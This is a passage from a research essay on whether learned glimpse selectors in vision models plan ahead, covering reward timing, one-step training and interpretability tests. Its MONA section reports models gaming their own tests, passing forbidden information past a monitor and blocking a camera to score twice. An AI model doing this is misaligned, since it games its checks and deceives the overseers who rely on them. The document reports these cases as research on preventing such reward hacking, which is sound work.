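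The Q-learning selector still beat every hand-made policy after each of the four close-ups. Scores measure the overlap between predicted and correct regions, out of 100. The selector led a policy that visited the four quarters of the image in random order by 1.3 points after one close-up, 1.4 after two, 1.0 after three and 0.3 after four.

The lead may have shrunk because the four quarters cover the whole scene exactly once. On the shelf with four compartments, a plan of that kind beat the greedy selector. CanViT's greedy selector didn't lose, but a selector trained for the result after four close-ups might have done better. Berreby and colleagues leave longer horizons to future work.

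The model's perception mattered much more here than its choice of glimpses. With only a view of the whole scene, before a selector had chosen anything, CanViT scored 38.5, compared with 27.6 for the best earlier model that worked from glimpses. CanViT stayed ahead of the earlier models even when it took the smallest crops first, an order that was worse than random. Berreby and colleagues conclude that perception, not glimpse selection, had been the bottleneck. Part of CanViT's advantage comes from DINOv3, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of CanViT's design. But the 11-point gap is far larger than the learned selector's lead over the best hand-made policy, which was never more than 0.7.

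The order of the glimpses also affected CanViT's accuracy, which peaked higher when the same 21 crops went from large to small than from small to large. An observer that follows Bayes' rule would reach the same belief from the same observations of a still image in any order. CanViT, however, apparently interprets a close-up better when it has already seen the surroundings. An early glimpse can therefore help the network interpret later ones, even if it does not affect where the network looks next.

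### Rewarding each glimpse or the final answer

Hassler and colleagues also reward each fixation only for its own reduction in loss. Their system, FoAViS, receives an image that is sharp at the point of fixation and less sharp further away. It starts at the centre and then chooses three more fixations. Unlike the CanViT study, theirs compares this reward with one given at the end of the sequence.

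For this comparison, they froze a network that had learned from random fixations and trained only the selector. One version rewarded each fixation for the improvement it produced, while the other gave every fixation in a sequence the same reward, based on the final loss. Both versions trained with four glimpses. The table shows their accuracy with different numbers of glimpses on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories.

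| Glimpses | Random fixations | Reward at the end | Reward for each fixation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.2% | 63.1% | 63.5% |
| 4 | 63.5% | 65.3% | 65.9% |
| 6 | 64.7% | 65.0% | 66.5% |
| 10 | 65.8% | 64.2% | 66.6% |

If training on the final reward had led the selector to give up early accuracy for a better final answer, it should have been less accurate than the selector trained on the immediate reward after two glimpses, and more accurate after four. It was less accurate at both points. The result gives no sign that training on the whole sequence produced useful lookahead, but it doesn't prove that the immediate reward is better, because the difference at four glimpses was small and there were only two training runs of each kind. Either the training signal was too noisy to learn from, or planning helps little in classifying these photographs.

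The results beyond four glimpses are harder to interpret. The selector rewarded at the end did worse than random fixations, perhaps because it had learned to choose glimpses poorly. But a selector that had planned well for exactly four glimpses might also do badly when given ten.

With four glimpses, a FoAViS network trained and tested on random fixations reached 63.7% on ImageNet. Giving the same network fixations from a learned selector raised this to 66.3%, and a network trained together with its selector reached 68.5%. So nearly half of the gain came from the network adapting to the fixations, and that part of the gain doesn't show how far ahead the selector looked. When the task was to label the parts of a scene, a network trained on random fixations did about as well with a fixed triangle of fixations as with learned ones.

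### First glimpses that nobody has to choose

In a large image, the most obvious context glimpse is a blurred view of the whole scene. CanViT's learned selectors always receive this view first, so they never have to learn that it is useful. The same is true of AdaptiveNN, a 2025 image classifier by Wang and colleagues. Hassler and colleagues report that it starts with a low-resolution version of the full image and learns where to look from rewards based on its task performance. Such rewards can be given for single glimpses or whole sequences, so this description doesn't show how far ahead AdaptiveNN is trained to look.

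Hassler and colleagues also describe AdaGlimpse, a system that learned by itself to start with an overview and then zoom in. This could be lookahead, but an overview often provides a lot of information about the answer immediately, in which case a greedy selector would choose it too. The earlier example of small print in a large image would be a better test.

Prisadnikov, Paudel and colleagues (2025), in *Vision encoders should be image size agnostic and task driven*, let the selector choose its first glimpse. At each step, their transformer receives 16 crops with the same centre, from a tiny detail to nearly the whole image, all resized to 16 by 16 pixels, so the computation doesn't grow with the size of the image. They trained the transformer on random locations, froze it, and then trained a selector with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each image, GRPO samples a group of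 glimpse sequences, here 16, and makes the choices in a sequence more likely if its reward was above the group's average.

They describe the same two rewards that Hassler and colleagues compared, one shared by all eight glimpses in a sequence and one given to each glimpse for its own reduction in loss. They report one set of results without saying which reward produced it.

In those results, choosing locations with the selector instead of at random raised accuracy from 36% to 51% after one glimpse, from 55% to 62% after four, and from 60% to 65% after eight. The gain was largest at the first glimpse, when the selector had no information about the image. Its choice depends only on the transformer's memory, which starts out the same for every image, and it chooses without randomness at test time, so its first glimpse must be at the same point in every image. A good fixed starting point, probably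 near the centre, would explain the whole 15-point gain.

### Vision-language models that direct their own attention

In principle, training a vision-language model on whole answers gives it a long horizon. In *GazeVLM*, Ebouky, Carrino and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write "look" actions, each with the coordinates of a region, as part of its reasoning. During training, a look weakened the model's attention to the rest of the image. After training, they removed this mechanism, and the model still focused on the regions it named. The full image stays in the model's input, so a look redirects attention without adding detail, whereas FOVEA gives its model new crops.

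GazeVLM also uses GRPO, with eight answers per question and one total reward per answer. A correct answer earns 1.5 points if it includes at least one valid look and 0.7 if it doesn't, with small adjustments for format, overlapping looks and length. This encourages the model to look even when looking doesn't help, so a look is weak evidence that the model needed one.

The trained model averaged 1.19 looks per question on HRBench-4k, a test with high-resolution images. DeepEyes, an agent that zooms by cropping the image, averaged 1.81 zooms. When a model looks only once before answering, it has no later look to plan for, no matter how many steps the reward covers.

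GazeVLM might also learn to take context glimpses without learning their value from the reward. Before reinforcement learning, it was trained to imitate examples written by a larger model, which was told to look at a chart's legend and axes before its data. A glimpse of the legend is almost purely a context glimpse, because it shows which line to read but not the value. If GazeVLM looks at the legend first, it may only be copying the order in its examples.

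The model is prompted to write down what it needs to examine before it looks. It may list several looks in advance, which none of the other image systems here do, but it can do this without predicting what they will show. Ebouky and colleagues tested whether the looks mattered by preventing the model from making any. Accuracy fell from 82% to 76% on 100 questions about 4K images and from 76% to 71% on 100 about 8K images. They didn't test whether the written plan determined the looks, or whether the first look depended on later ones.

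The table compares the selectors whose rewards these studies describe. None of them simulates the results of future glimpses when it chooses.

| System | Timing of reward | Training horizon | Internal model | Test of lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAFA | At the end | Whole sequence | None | Never measured the context on CUBE-NM |
| Opportunistic Learning | After each feature | Whole sequence | None | Regularly measured the context, not always first |
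| ODIN, model-based version | After each feature | Whole sequence | Used only in training | No choices reported for CUBE-NM |
| CanViT selectors | After each glimpse | One glimpse | None | None |
| FoAViS | After each glimpse | One glimpse | None | Reward at the end gave no improvement |
| Image-size-agnostic transformer | At the end or after each glimpse | Eight glimpses or one | None | None |
| GazeVLM | After the full answer | Whole answer | No separate model; writes a plan | None |

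The image systems lack a test like CUBE-NM, where researchers know the best policy and can calculate how much a greedy selector loses. On photographs, nobody knows how much better a perfect planner would do than a greedy selector. A greedy selector that beats the alternatives may be close to the best possible, or it and the alternatives may all be missing the same useful first glimpse.

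## Does one-step training keep a selector one-step?

CanViT's selectors and FoAViS learned from rewards for each glimpse's immediate result. A designer might choose this training to get a component that only filters an image for useful detail. People can check such a filter one glimpse at a time, which is easier than judging a glimpse whose benefit comes three steps later.

Rewarding immediate results gives a selector no reason to start with the context glimpse C. But if the selector sometimes tries C during training, it still learns to look next at the patch C indicates, because that second glimpse is rewarded immediately. It then lacks only the first step, choosing C. That step could come from a memory that later losses help to train, an outer process that picks the best of several selectors, a judge that accounts for later glimpses when it sets the reward, or a pretrained model that could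 already plan.

### Later losses and a shared memory

Let $h_i$ be a glimpse system's memory after glimpse $i$, $\ell_i$ the loss of the answer at that point, and $\theta_i$ the network's parameters as used at step $i$. The parameters are the same at every step, so if training adds up the losses, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\sum_j\ell_j=\sum_i\Big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i+\sum_{j>i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j\Big].$$

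The first term adjusts the computation at step $i$ to improve the answer at step $i$. The second adjusts it to improve later answers, and it gets there through the chain of memories:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j=\frac{\partial\ell_j}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial h_{j-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial h_{i+1}}{\partial h_i}\,\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial\theta_i}.$$

A programmer can cut this path by treating the memory as a fixed input at each new step. The memory still carries information forward, but training corrections no longer pass back through it to earlier steps.

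In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) measured how the cut affects language models, which predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using internal states from earlier tokens. In an artificial task, a small model received a stream of random numbers. At some positions it only had to repeat the current number, but at others, chosen at random, it had to add up a sine function of each of the previous ten. Because the model had only two layers, it did best by computing each sine when the number arrived, before the result was useful. In one version of the task, the error was 0.003 after normal training and 1.03 after training with the path cut, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

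On ordinary text, the cut mattered far less. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training, 3.40 with the path cut, and 5.33 with no access to earlier tokens. The cut left 94% of the benefit of having earlier tokens. Wu and colleagues conclude that small models mostly reuse "breadcrumbs", features that helped with the current token and happen to help with later ones too. In the Pythia models, the gap between normal training and training with the cut grew with size, from 70 million parameters to 2.8 billion. But those models had started from normal training, so the larger gaps may partly reflect how much the cut disrupted preparation they had already learned.

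Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) later found a much larger gap, 3.29 against 2.53, in tiny models trained on children's stories (*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*). Their cut also stopped later losses from training the weights that prepare earlier states for reuse, which may explain part of the difference. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) gave prediction and memory separate streams of computation, which lowered the loss at all five sizes they tried. The loss was about 0.02 lower than in a control with the same extra computation but no separation. Preparing for later tokens does seem to interfere with predicting the next one, but only slightly.

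All of this concerns what a network stores. A glimpse selector also determines what it sees next, whereas a language model in this kind of training reads fixed text, so its predictions don't affect the next token it receives. Suppose a memory is trained on random sequences of A, B and C. When C comes first, the best answer is a 50/50 guess whatever the network stores, so the immediate loss doesn't train it to record which patch C indicated, but the loss after the next glimpse does. An open path therefore produces a memory that a multi-step selector could use, but it gives the selector no credit for choosing C.

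Whether a choice gets credit for later losses depends on how the selector learns. If the system samples a location and reinforces it by its immediate reward alone, later losses can change the memory the choice depends on, but the choice gets no credit for them. If the choice is soft, as in NM-PPG's training, gradients from later losses flow back through it. Each loss is immediate, but their sum acts like ODIN's running total, which favours C. To keep the selector one-step, a designer would have to block those gradients at the choice.

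This was unlikely in CanViT, because Berreby and colleagues froze its memory before training the selectors. Even while they were training the memory, the gradient from each loss went back at most one glimpse.

Rofin and colleagues also identify an effect that remains after the cut. Because a network uses the same weights at every position, a feature it learns where the feature is useful can also appear where it isn't. This could matter for glimpses that earn no immediate reward. In three-bit parity with some irrelevant patches and a fixed budget of three, the first two glimpses earn nothing. The third earns one bit if it happens to complete the set of relevant patches, so the selector may learn from those cases to prefer relevant patches. If it uses the same network at every step, the preference could spread to the first two glimpses, where no reward would correct it. In the example with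 A, B and C, the reward would correct such a preference, because A earns more than C at the first glimpse.

### Picking the best of several short-sighted learners

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) used population-based training to test whether an outer loop can undo short-sighted training. Population-based training runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate.

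Their learners played a prisoner's dilemma against their own previous move. Defecting added half a point immediately but subtracted a full point at the next step, so a learner that always defected got −0.5 per step and one that always cooperated got 0. Each learner used a discount factor of 0 and, without the outer loop, nearly always learned to defect. With large populations and short intervals, the outer loop often produced learners that cooperated.

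Population-based training produced cooperation even though it compared learners only by their reward at the last step of each interval, not over whole episodes. Cooperation appeared even when an interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happened partly because a learner that is cooperating now has probably just cooperated, which raises its current reward. In a control experiment, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised the summed reward over the interval. Cooperation then appeared only when intervals were longer than one step, as expected if the longer horizon was responsible.

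In another control, a Q-learner with a discount of 0 and no outer loop ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so it partly credited the current move with the previous move's reward. This happened only from an artificial starting point. Without it, the learner always defected.

A, B and C would be an easier case for an outer loop that scores final answers. With a budget of two glimpses and 100 test images, starting with C beats starting with A by almost six standard errors, so the loop would easily detect a selector that starts with C. Producing such a selector is harder, because the inner training discourages starting with C. One could still arise if it explored a lot or learned slowly, and copying would then spread it.

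Scoring selectors by their average immediate reward wouldn't prevent this, because averaging over a whole sequence is equivalent to scoring the final result. Krueger and colleagues offer a better remedy, context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that when one learner gives up immediate reward, another gets the later benefit. It reduced cooperation to nearly normal levels in most settings but failed in a simulated news recommender. A version for glimpses would score each selector on records that other selectors had produced.

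Choosing which version of a trained network to keep is a weak form of the same selection. Berreby and colleagues tested each CanViT selector at eight points in training and reported results for both the final version and the one with the lowest average loss over all four close-ups. With Q-learning, the lowest-loss versions scored 0.06 points lower than the final ones after the first close-up and 0.07 higher after the fourth. Lookahead would produce that pattern, but the differences are about the size of the margins of error, and the selectors trained with REINFORCE don't show the pattern.

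### An immediate reward that looks ahead

A selector trained on one glimpse at a time can still learn foresight if the reward for each glimpse accounts for its later usefulness. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through a sequence of actions that its designers would not want. Each action is trained only on its own reward, but this reward includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The system can then learn long strategies only if the overseer can see why they would be useful.

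In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the first step depended on whether the test cases were correct, but not on how thorough they were. Ordinary reinforcement learning led the model to write trivial test cases that its code could easily pass, so it earned a high measured reward even though the code did badly on better, hidden tests. With MONA, the model earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code. In another two-step task, ordinary training, but not MONA, led a model to pass forbidden information from its first step to its second without alerting a monitor.

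The third environment was a small grid on which an agent had to push a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so the agent could score twice by first blocking the camera with the other box. Pushing a box in earned 1 point and each step subtracted 0.01, so the immediate reward alone gave the agent no guidance until the last push. Farquhar and colleagues added an approval score derived from a policy that did the job properly, and the agent learned the whole sequence with a training horizon of one step. Longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. With a noisier approval score, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job well.

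The same thing must happen with glimpses if the judge is accurate. In the recursion for $V_h$, if the reward for a glimpse is $V_{h-1}$ of the belief it leads to, minus its cost, then choosing the glimpse with the highest immediate reward is the same as choosing by $Q_h$. A judge that plans two glimpses deep rates C above A, so a selector with a discount of 0 learns to start with C. On the horizon view this selector plans, although the judge did the lookahead. How a real judge would rate glimpses is less certain. A vision-language model asked to rate crops for usefulness might well give a high rating to looking at a chart's legend first.

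How the judge forms its rating also matters. When Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model play out the rest of the task and based approval on the results, multi-step reward hacking returned. They describe a range of judges, from an overseer who only predicts whether an action will help to one who observes the real outcome of the whole sequence, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning. A designer who wants a filter needs a reward outside this range that measures only what the glimpse has just achieved, as CanViT's does.

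### Starting from a model that can already plan

GazeVLM and similar systems start from a pretrained model, which may already have some ability to plan. The best evidence for this comes from text. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a language model as planning only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model both to write that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. They gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose "an" before writing "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model usually got "an" right, while the two smallest always chose "a". Removing the internal features for the later word made correct uses of "an" less likely, and strengthening them fixed many errors.

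The evidence for planning further ahead is mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning of rhymes and answers in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen found that even large Qwen-3 models seldom plan far ahead when completing a rhyming couplet. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from many models' internal activity at the end of the first line, but only Gemma-3-27B used that information to produce the rhyme. The small models in *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) selected a rhyme only when they wrote it. A model can contain information without using it, so the experiments that altered internal activity deserve more weight. They suggest that longer-range planning is uncommon in open models.

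These language models are not examples of planning that arose from strictly one-step training. They were trained to predict the next token, but in normal training the losses on later tokens also shape the computation at earlier ones. The models also chose words rather than glimpses, and a model that prepares for a rhyme may still assign no value to a context glimpse.

If a pretrained model did assign value to context glimpses, further training on immediate rewards would discourage them only in situations where the model took them during that training. A designer might train the model on photographs containing nothing like C, then use it on charts, where it could still look at the legend first. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in MONA, which removes the incentive for multi-step reward hacking but doesn't guarantee that a model won't do it.

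### An experiment on glimpse selectors

None of these experiments trained a glimpse selector on immediate rewards and then tested whether it looked ahead. Berreby and colleagues trained one this way but did not run that test.

Researchers could test this with images built like the example with A, B and C. The baseline would be a new selector with a frozen memory, sampled choices, a discount of 0 and a reward measured from the answer, with no selection between versions. An untrained selector would start with C about a third of the time, but after training the baseline should almost never do so. Researchers could then relax these conditions one at a time.

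| Possible source of lookahead | Change to the baseline | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Shared memory | Train memory and selector together, with soft choices | The same training with the path cut |
| Outer loop | Copy the selectors with the best final accuracy | Copy selectors at random |
| Judge | Reward each glimpse by a judge's rating of its later use | A judge that rates only what the glimpse has shown |
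| Pretrained model | Start from a model that already looks at C first | The same network with random starting weights |

The main result would be how often each selector started with C when it had two glimpses. A version in which C pointed to a random patch would show whether the selector chose C because it was useful. The pretrained model would also need a test on a new kind of image, because the rewards might remove the behaviour only on the kind it trained on.

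The number of training runs would matter more than the number of images. If a route produced lookahead in one run out of three, as in the Q-learning control, an experiment with three runs would miss it 30% of the time, and one with ten runs would miss it less than 2% of the time.

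## Telling a planner from a trained habit

With two glimpses, a selector is always right if it looks first at patch C and then at the patch that C indicates. A search program, a trained habit and a one-step latent score can all do this, so choosing C doesn't show which one the selector uses. To find out, researchers have to change the problem, the selector's computation or its internal activity, and see whether it still chooses C.

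### Cutting two glimpses to one

If only one glimpse is left, looking at C gives 50% accuracy and looking at A or B gives 75%. A selector that accounts for the number of remaining glimpses switches from C to A or B, while one with a fixed habit still looks at C. As in the experiment by Hoppe and Rothkopf, the switch is the evidence of planning, since a greedy selector looks at A whether it has one glimpse or two.

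A switch doesn't show that the selector simulated anything. *BRiG-AFA* would pass because it has a separate network for each number of glimpses left. A harder test uses a budget that was missing from training. The example with A, B and C is too small for this, because any order gives 100% accuracy with three glimpses. Context parity with two blocks of two bits works better. With three glimpses, the best plan starts with the context and gives 100%. With two, starting with the context leaves a glimpse for only one bit, which gives 50%, while looking at both bits of either block gives 75%. A search program would skip the context as soon as it was given a budget of two. A policy trained only on budgets of one and three might do so by luck, so the test would need several problems of this kind.

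Failing the test is weak evidence against planning if the selector has no information about the budget. FoAViS chooses each fixation from its memory of earlier glimpses, which doesn't include how many are left, so its first few fixations must be the same whether it will get four or ten. The selectors that Hassler and colleagues rewarded for the result after four glimpses did worse than random fixations when given ten, but they might have behaved differently if the number of glimpses had been part of their input.

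Accuracy can also change for reasons unrelated to where the system looks. In another comparison, Hassler and colleagues trained one network to answer after every glimpse and another to answer only after the fourth. When they stopped both after a single glimpse, the first was right 55.3% of the time and the second 46.2%. Neither network had chosen where to look, because that glimpse was always at the centre of the image. The difference came from how well they could answer early. Recording which patch a selector looks at is therefore better than inferring it from accuracy.

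### Changing what C means

The second test reverses what C indicates, as in the earlier example of swapped labels, and the experimenter gives the selector the new rule without retraining it. A selector that uses its observation model scores 100%, while one that follows a trained habit scores 50%.

The difference would be larger on CUBE-NM, the task from *AFABench*. Suppose there are five blocks, a budget of four measurements and no noise, and the experimenter reassigns the context values so that each indicates a different block. A selector that uses the new assignment can still identify the class every time. A selector that follows its trained habit measures the context, then takes its other three measurements in an inactive block, where they all read 0.5. It then has to guess among eight classes, so its accuracy is 12.5%.

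Before attributing a failure to the selector, the experimenter should check that the system applies the new rule when A, B and C are all visible. A few images are enough, because a system that applies the new rule will answer correctly every time, while one that still uses the old rule will be right half the time. If the system answers correctly here but still looks at the wrong patch when it has to choose, it has the right model but doesn't use it to choose. Some networks have no input for a new rule. Their failure wouldn't prove that they rely on habit, because they could still be simulating glimpses with an internal model that nobody knows how to edit.

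Passing the test is also limited evidence of planning, because the best first glimpse is still C after C is reversed. The test therefore shows only how the selector chooses its second glimpse, which requires looking only one step ahead. A selector could pass by starting with C out of habit and then consulting its model. It could even pass by having learned to look at the other patch whenever somebody mentions a reversal.

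To test the first glimpse, the experimenter has to change which patch gives the context. Suppose a fourth patch, E, has always pointed to A or B at random, and the experimenter tells the selector that C and E have swapped roles. A search program starts with E and scores 100%. A selector that starts with C out of habit learns nothing from it and has one glimpse left for A or B, so it scores 75%.

A latent score also passes this version, because E now provides the bit of information about the context that C used to provide. Changing the description of the hidden cause distinguishes the latent score from exact lookahead. When the colour of the irrelevant patch D is added to the cause, the latent score selects D and its accuracy falls to 50%, while a depth-two search still gets 100%. Sengupta made a change of this kind to 295 fitted models, and the values computed by exact lookahead moved by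 at most $2\times10^{-15}$, which is rounding error. Researchers can run this test only on programs whose hidden cause they can edit, so they can't use it on people or most neural networks.

### Closing the later patches

If a selector chooses C because of where it can look next, it should stop choosing C when it can no longer look there. Suppose the experimenter announces that A and B will close after the first glimpse. The selector still has two glimpses, but if it uses the first on C, the second can't help. A depth-two search starts with A or B and gets 75%, while a latent score or a habit still starts with C and gets 50%.

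Because the budget hasn't changed, this test also detects policies that have only learned a different first glimpse for each budget. *BRiG-AFA* would use its two-glimpse network and start with C.

The closure can also be uncertain. If A and B stay open with probability $q$, starting with C gives an accuracy of $0.5+0.5q$. Starting with A gives 0.75 regardless of $q$, because a second glimpse after A adds nothing. A planner should start with C when $q$ is above one half and with A when it is below. The threshold is the same for a planner that maximizes information instead of accuracy, since C is then worth $q$ bits and A is worth 0.5. A policy never trained with closures would be unlikely to switch at this threshold by chance, but one trained with varying $q$ could learn it without simulating anything.

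*LEAP* (2026) made a related comparison using a four-legged robot that steers its own camera as it walks towards a goal. One policy kept the camera mostly below the horizon and pointing forward, and most of its camera movements surveyed the goal and the terrain. Another policy had the same control over the camera but received accurate maps, and it let the camera drift to a corner of its range. The robot therefore learned to direct its camera only when it needed what the camera could show. But the two policies were trained separately, so the comparison doesn't show whether the first would stop looking around if it were given the maps, which is what the test with closed patches checks.

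### Taking computation away

If we disable the second step of a depth-two search, it becomes a greedy selector. It starts with A instead of C, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. A trained habit has no search to disable, so its accuracy stays at 100%.

Removing the second step of the search should worsen only choices with a delayed benefit. When one glimpse is left, the search gets 75% with or without that step. If the experimenter makes it look at C first, the search without its second step still picks the right patch next, because the benefit is now immediate. If removing the step made these choices worse too, it would have damaged something more general, such as the observation model.

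Limiting a search is harder to interpret than disabling it, because the result depends on what the program does when it reaches the limit. Sengupta limited a depth-three search to 4,096 simulated results per choice. It did worse than a depth-two search, by 0.028 points per case on the noisy version of CUBE-NM and by 38 percentage points on a noiseless version. If the search reached the limit before it had evaluated any first measurement to depth three, it fell back on the one-step choice. A revised program completed the depth-two search first and used that choice as its fallback. It never did worse than the depth-two search.

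The order of the options can also matter. At somewhat higher limits the original program did better than the revised one, but only because its list of measurements happened to begin with the context. Similarly, a search with time to evaluate only two of the three patches A, B and C would find C if it came first on the list but miss it if it came last.

Many networks have no separate search to limit, but researchers can give some of them more time to compute. Bush and colleagues made their Sokoban network wait five steps before its first move, which gave it 15 more rounds of internal computation. During the wait, the routes they decoded from its activity became more accurate predictions of what it would later do. They also tested versions of the network saved throughout early training. The versions that represented these routes more accurately also had a larger increase in puzzles solved when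 given time to wait.

Researchers could run the same test on a recurrent glimpse selector. If extra time makes it switch from A to C when it has two glimpses but changes nothing when it has one, the time is probably helping it evaluate later glimpses. If extra time improves its choices in both cases, it could just be processing the image better. If extra time makes no difference, the selector may still be simulating later glimpses but finishing within its normal time.

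### Changing the future moves a network represents

A policy could pass all of these tests without searching if it had trained on enough budgets, rules and closures and received a description of each as input. To tell whether such a policy compares future glimpses when it chooses, researchers have to examine its internal activity. They have studied this most directly in games.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside the chess program Leela Chess Zero. They removed the program's explicit search, so the network had to choose each move in a single pass. They used 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. For each puzzle, they made a second version with a small alteration, such as an added or removed piece, that changed the stronger network's preferred move but had little effect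 on the weaker one's.

The network keeps separate internal activity for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues ran it on the original position and replaced the activity at one square with the activity from the altered position. When they did this in one of the later layers, at the square where the player's second move would land, the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. They also tested the other squares one at a time, except the one they had altered and the one where the first move would land. The most influential of these in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

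They also found a connection that often carried information from the square of the player's second move to the square of the first. Setting its value to zero, one of about 1.5 million values of the same type, lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. In a separate test, a simple classifier could identify the player's second move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

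This is good evidence that a network's representation of a future move can affect its current move, even when it runs no explicit search. But the puzzles were chosen to require looking ahead, and the experiments followed only one line of play, so they don't show that the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers several lines and processes positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned preferences can override the network's lookahead. A glimpse selector could therefore simulate later glimpses correctly and still choose out of habit.

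Bush and colleagues also made their Sokoban network carry out a plan they had chosen. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the network normally took the short one. They then altered its activity by adding the pattern for "never step here" on squares along the short route and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. Depending on which layer they altered, the network solved the level by the long route 90% to 99% of the time, compared with about 30% with random patterns of similar strength. When they changed the route for a box instead of the player, the success rate was 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns.

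The represented routes clearly influence what the network does. Bush and colleagues also require a planner to evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences. Their evidence that the network does this is weaker and consists mainly of examples like the replaced routes described earlier.

### The same experiment on future glimpses

With glimpses, researchers would have to look for something slightly different, because the result of a glimpse is less predictable than the result of a push in Sokoban. Before a selector looks at C, it has no information about whether its second glimpse should be at A or B. A classifier trained to predict the second glimpse at that point should do no better than chance, even if the selector is planning perfectly. A planner would have to represent a branching plan, to look at A if C indicates A and at B if C indicates B.

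The intervention should come before the first glimpse, because once the selector has seen C, changing its memory from "A" to "B" would send the next glimpse to B in both a planner and a habit. Suppose researchers could find the activity that represents the second glimpse and suppress it before the selector looks at anything. A planner would then value C at 50% and start with A, as if it had only one glimpse, while a habit would still start with C. Suppressing only one of the two branches would reduce C's value to 75%, the same as A's, so with any penalty for looking, a planner would look at A and stop. This graded effect would be hard to explain as general damage to the network.

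Nobody seems to have published such an intervention on a glimpse selector. Hassler and colleagues compared the fixation sequences of their trained selectors with those of people, which gives evidence only about behaviour. In *A Goal-driven Model of Visual Search in Natural Scenes Replicates Human Behavior*, Pourrahimi, Rish and Bashivan (2025) trained a network to find objects in photographs. They then applied simple decoders to its internal activity and recovered a map of how closely each part of the scene resembled the target. *Emergent brain-like representations in a goal-directed neural network model of visual search* also reports "prospective fixation signals" inside a search network.

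A signal that predicts a later fixation isn't enough to show planning. In a saliency model with inhibition of return, the second-highest peak on the map predicts the second fixation, although it has no effect on the first. Pourrahimi and colleagues' training method is another reason for caution. They first trained their network's memory to locate targets from random sequences of fixations. They then froze the memory and used rewards to train a small network to choose fixations based on it. The memory therefore can't have learned any signals about future fixations for their usefulness in choosing where to look.

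### Six selectors and five tests

The table gives the accuracy of six selectors on the problem with A, B and C. Each accuracy is for the best possible answer given what the selector saw, and each selector receives the new information if it has a way to use it. For the saliency selector, C stands out most, followed by A. The latent score uses the pair (context, answer) as its hidden cause. Both trained policies have learned to start with C when they have two glimpses, but neither has trained with a reversed C or with patches that can close. The simulator is a depth-two search.

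The results in the table can't show which definition of planning is correct, but each one affects which definitions the selector meets. A selector that switches from C to A when one glimpse is left is a planner under the horizon view. The simulation view requires more than that switch. The best behavioural evidence that a selector meets it is that the selector adapts to both the reversal and the closure, and loses only its delayed-value choices when its lookahead is disabled. Under the training view, the answer depends on how the selector learned, which these tests don't reveal. The score view is supported when a latent score gets 100% with two glimpses and no lookahead, but less so when the same score still chooses C with one glimpse.

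| Selector | Two glimpses | One glimpse | C reversed | A and B close after first look | Lookahead disabled | Counts as planning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 75% | 50% | 75% | 50% | 75% | No view |
| Greedy | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | No view |
| Latent score | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% | No view, but supports the score view |
| Trained habit | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | Training view, if trained on whole sequences |
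| Budget-aware policy | 100% | 75% | 50% | 50% | 100% | Horizon view, and training view if trained on whole sequences |
| Simulator | 100% | 75% | 100% | 75% | 75% | Horizon and simulation views |
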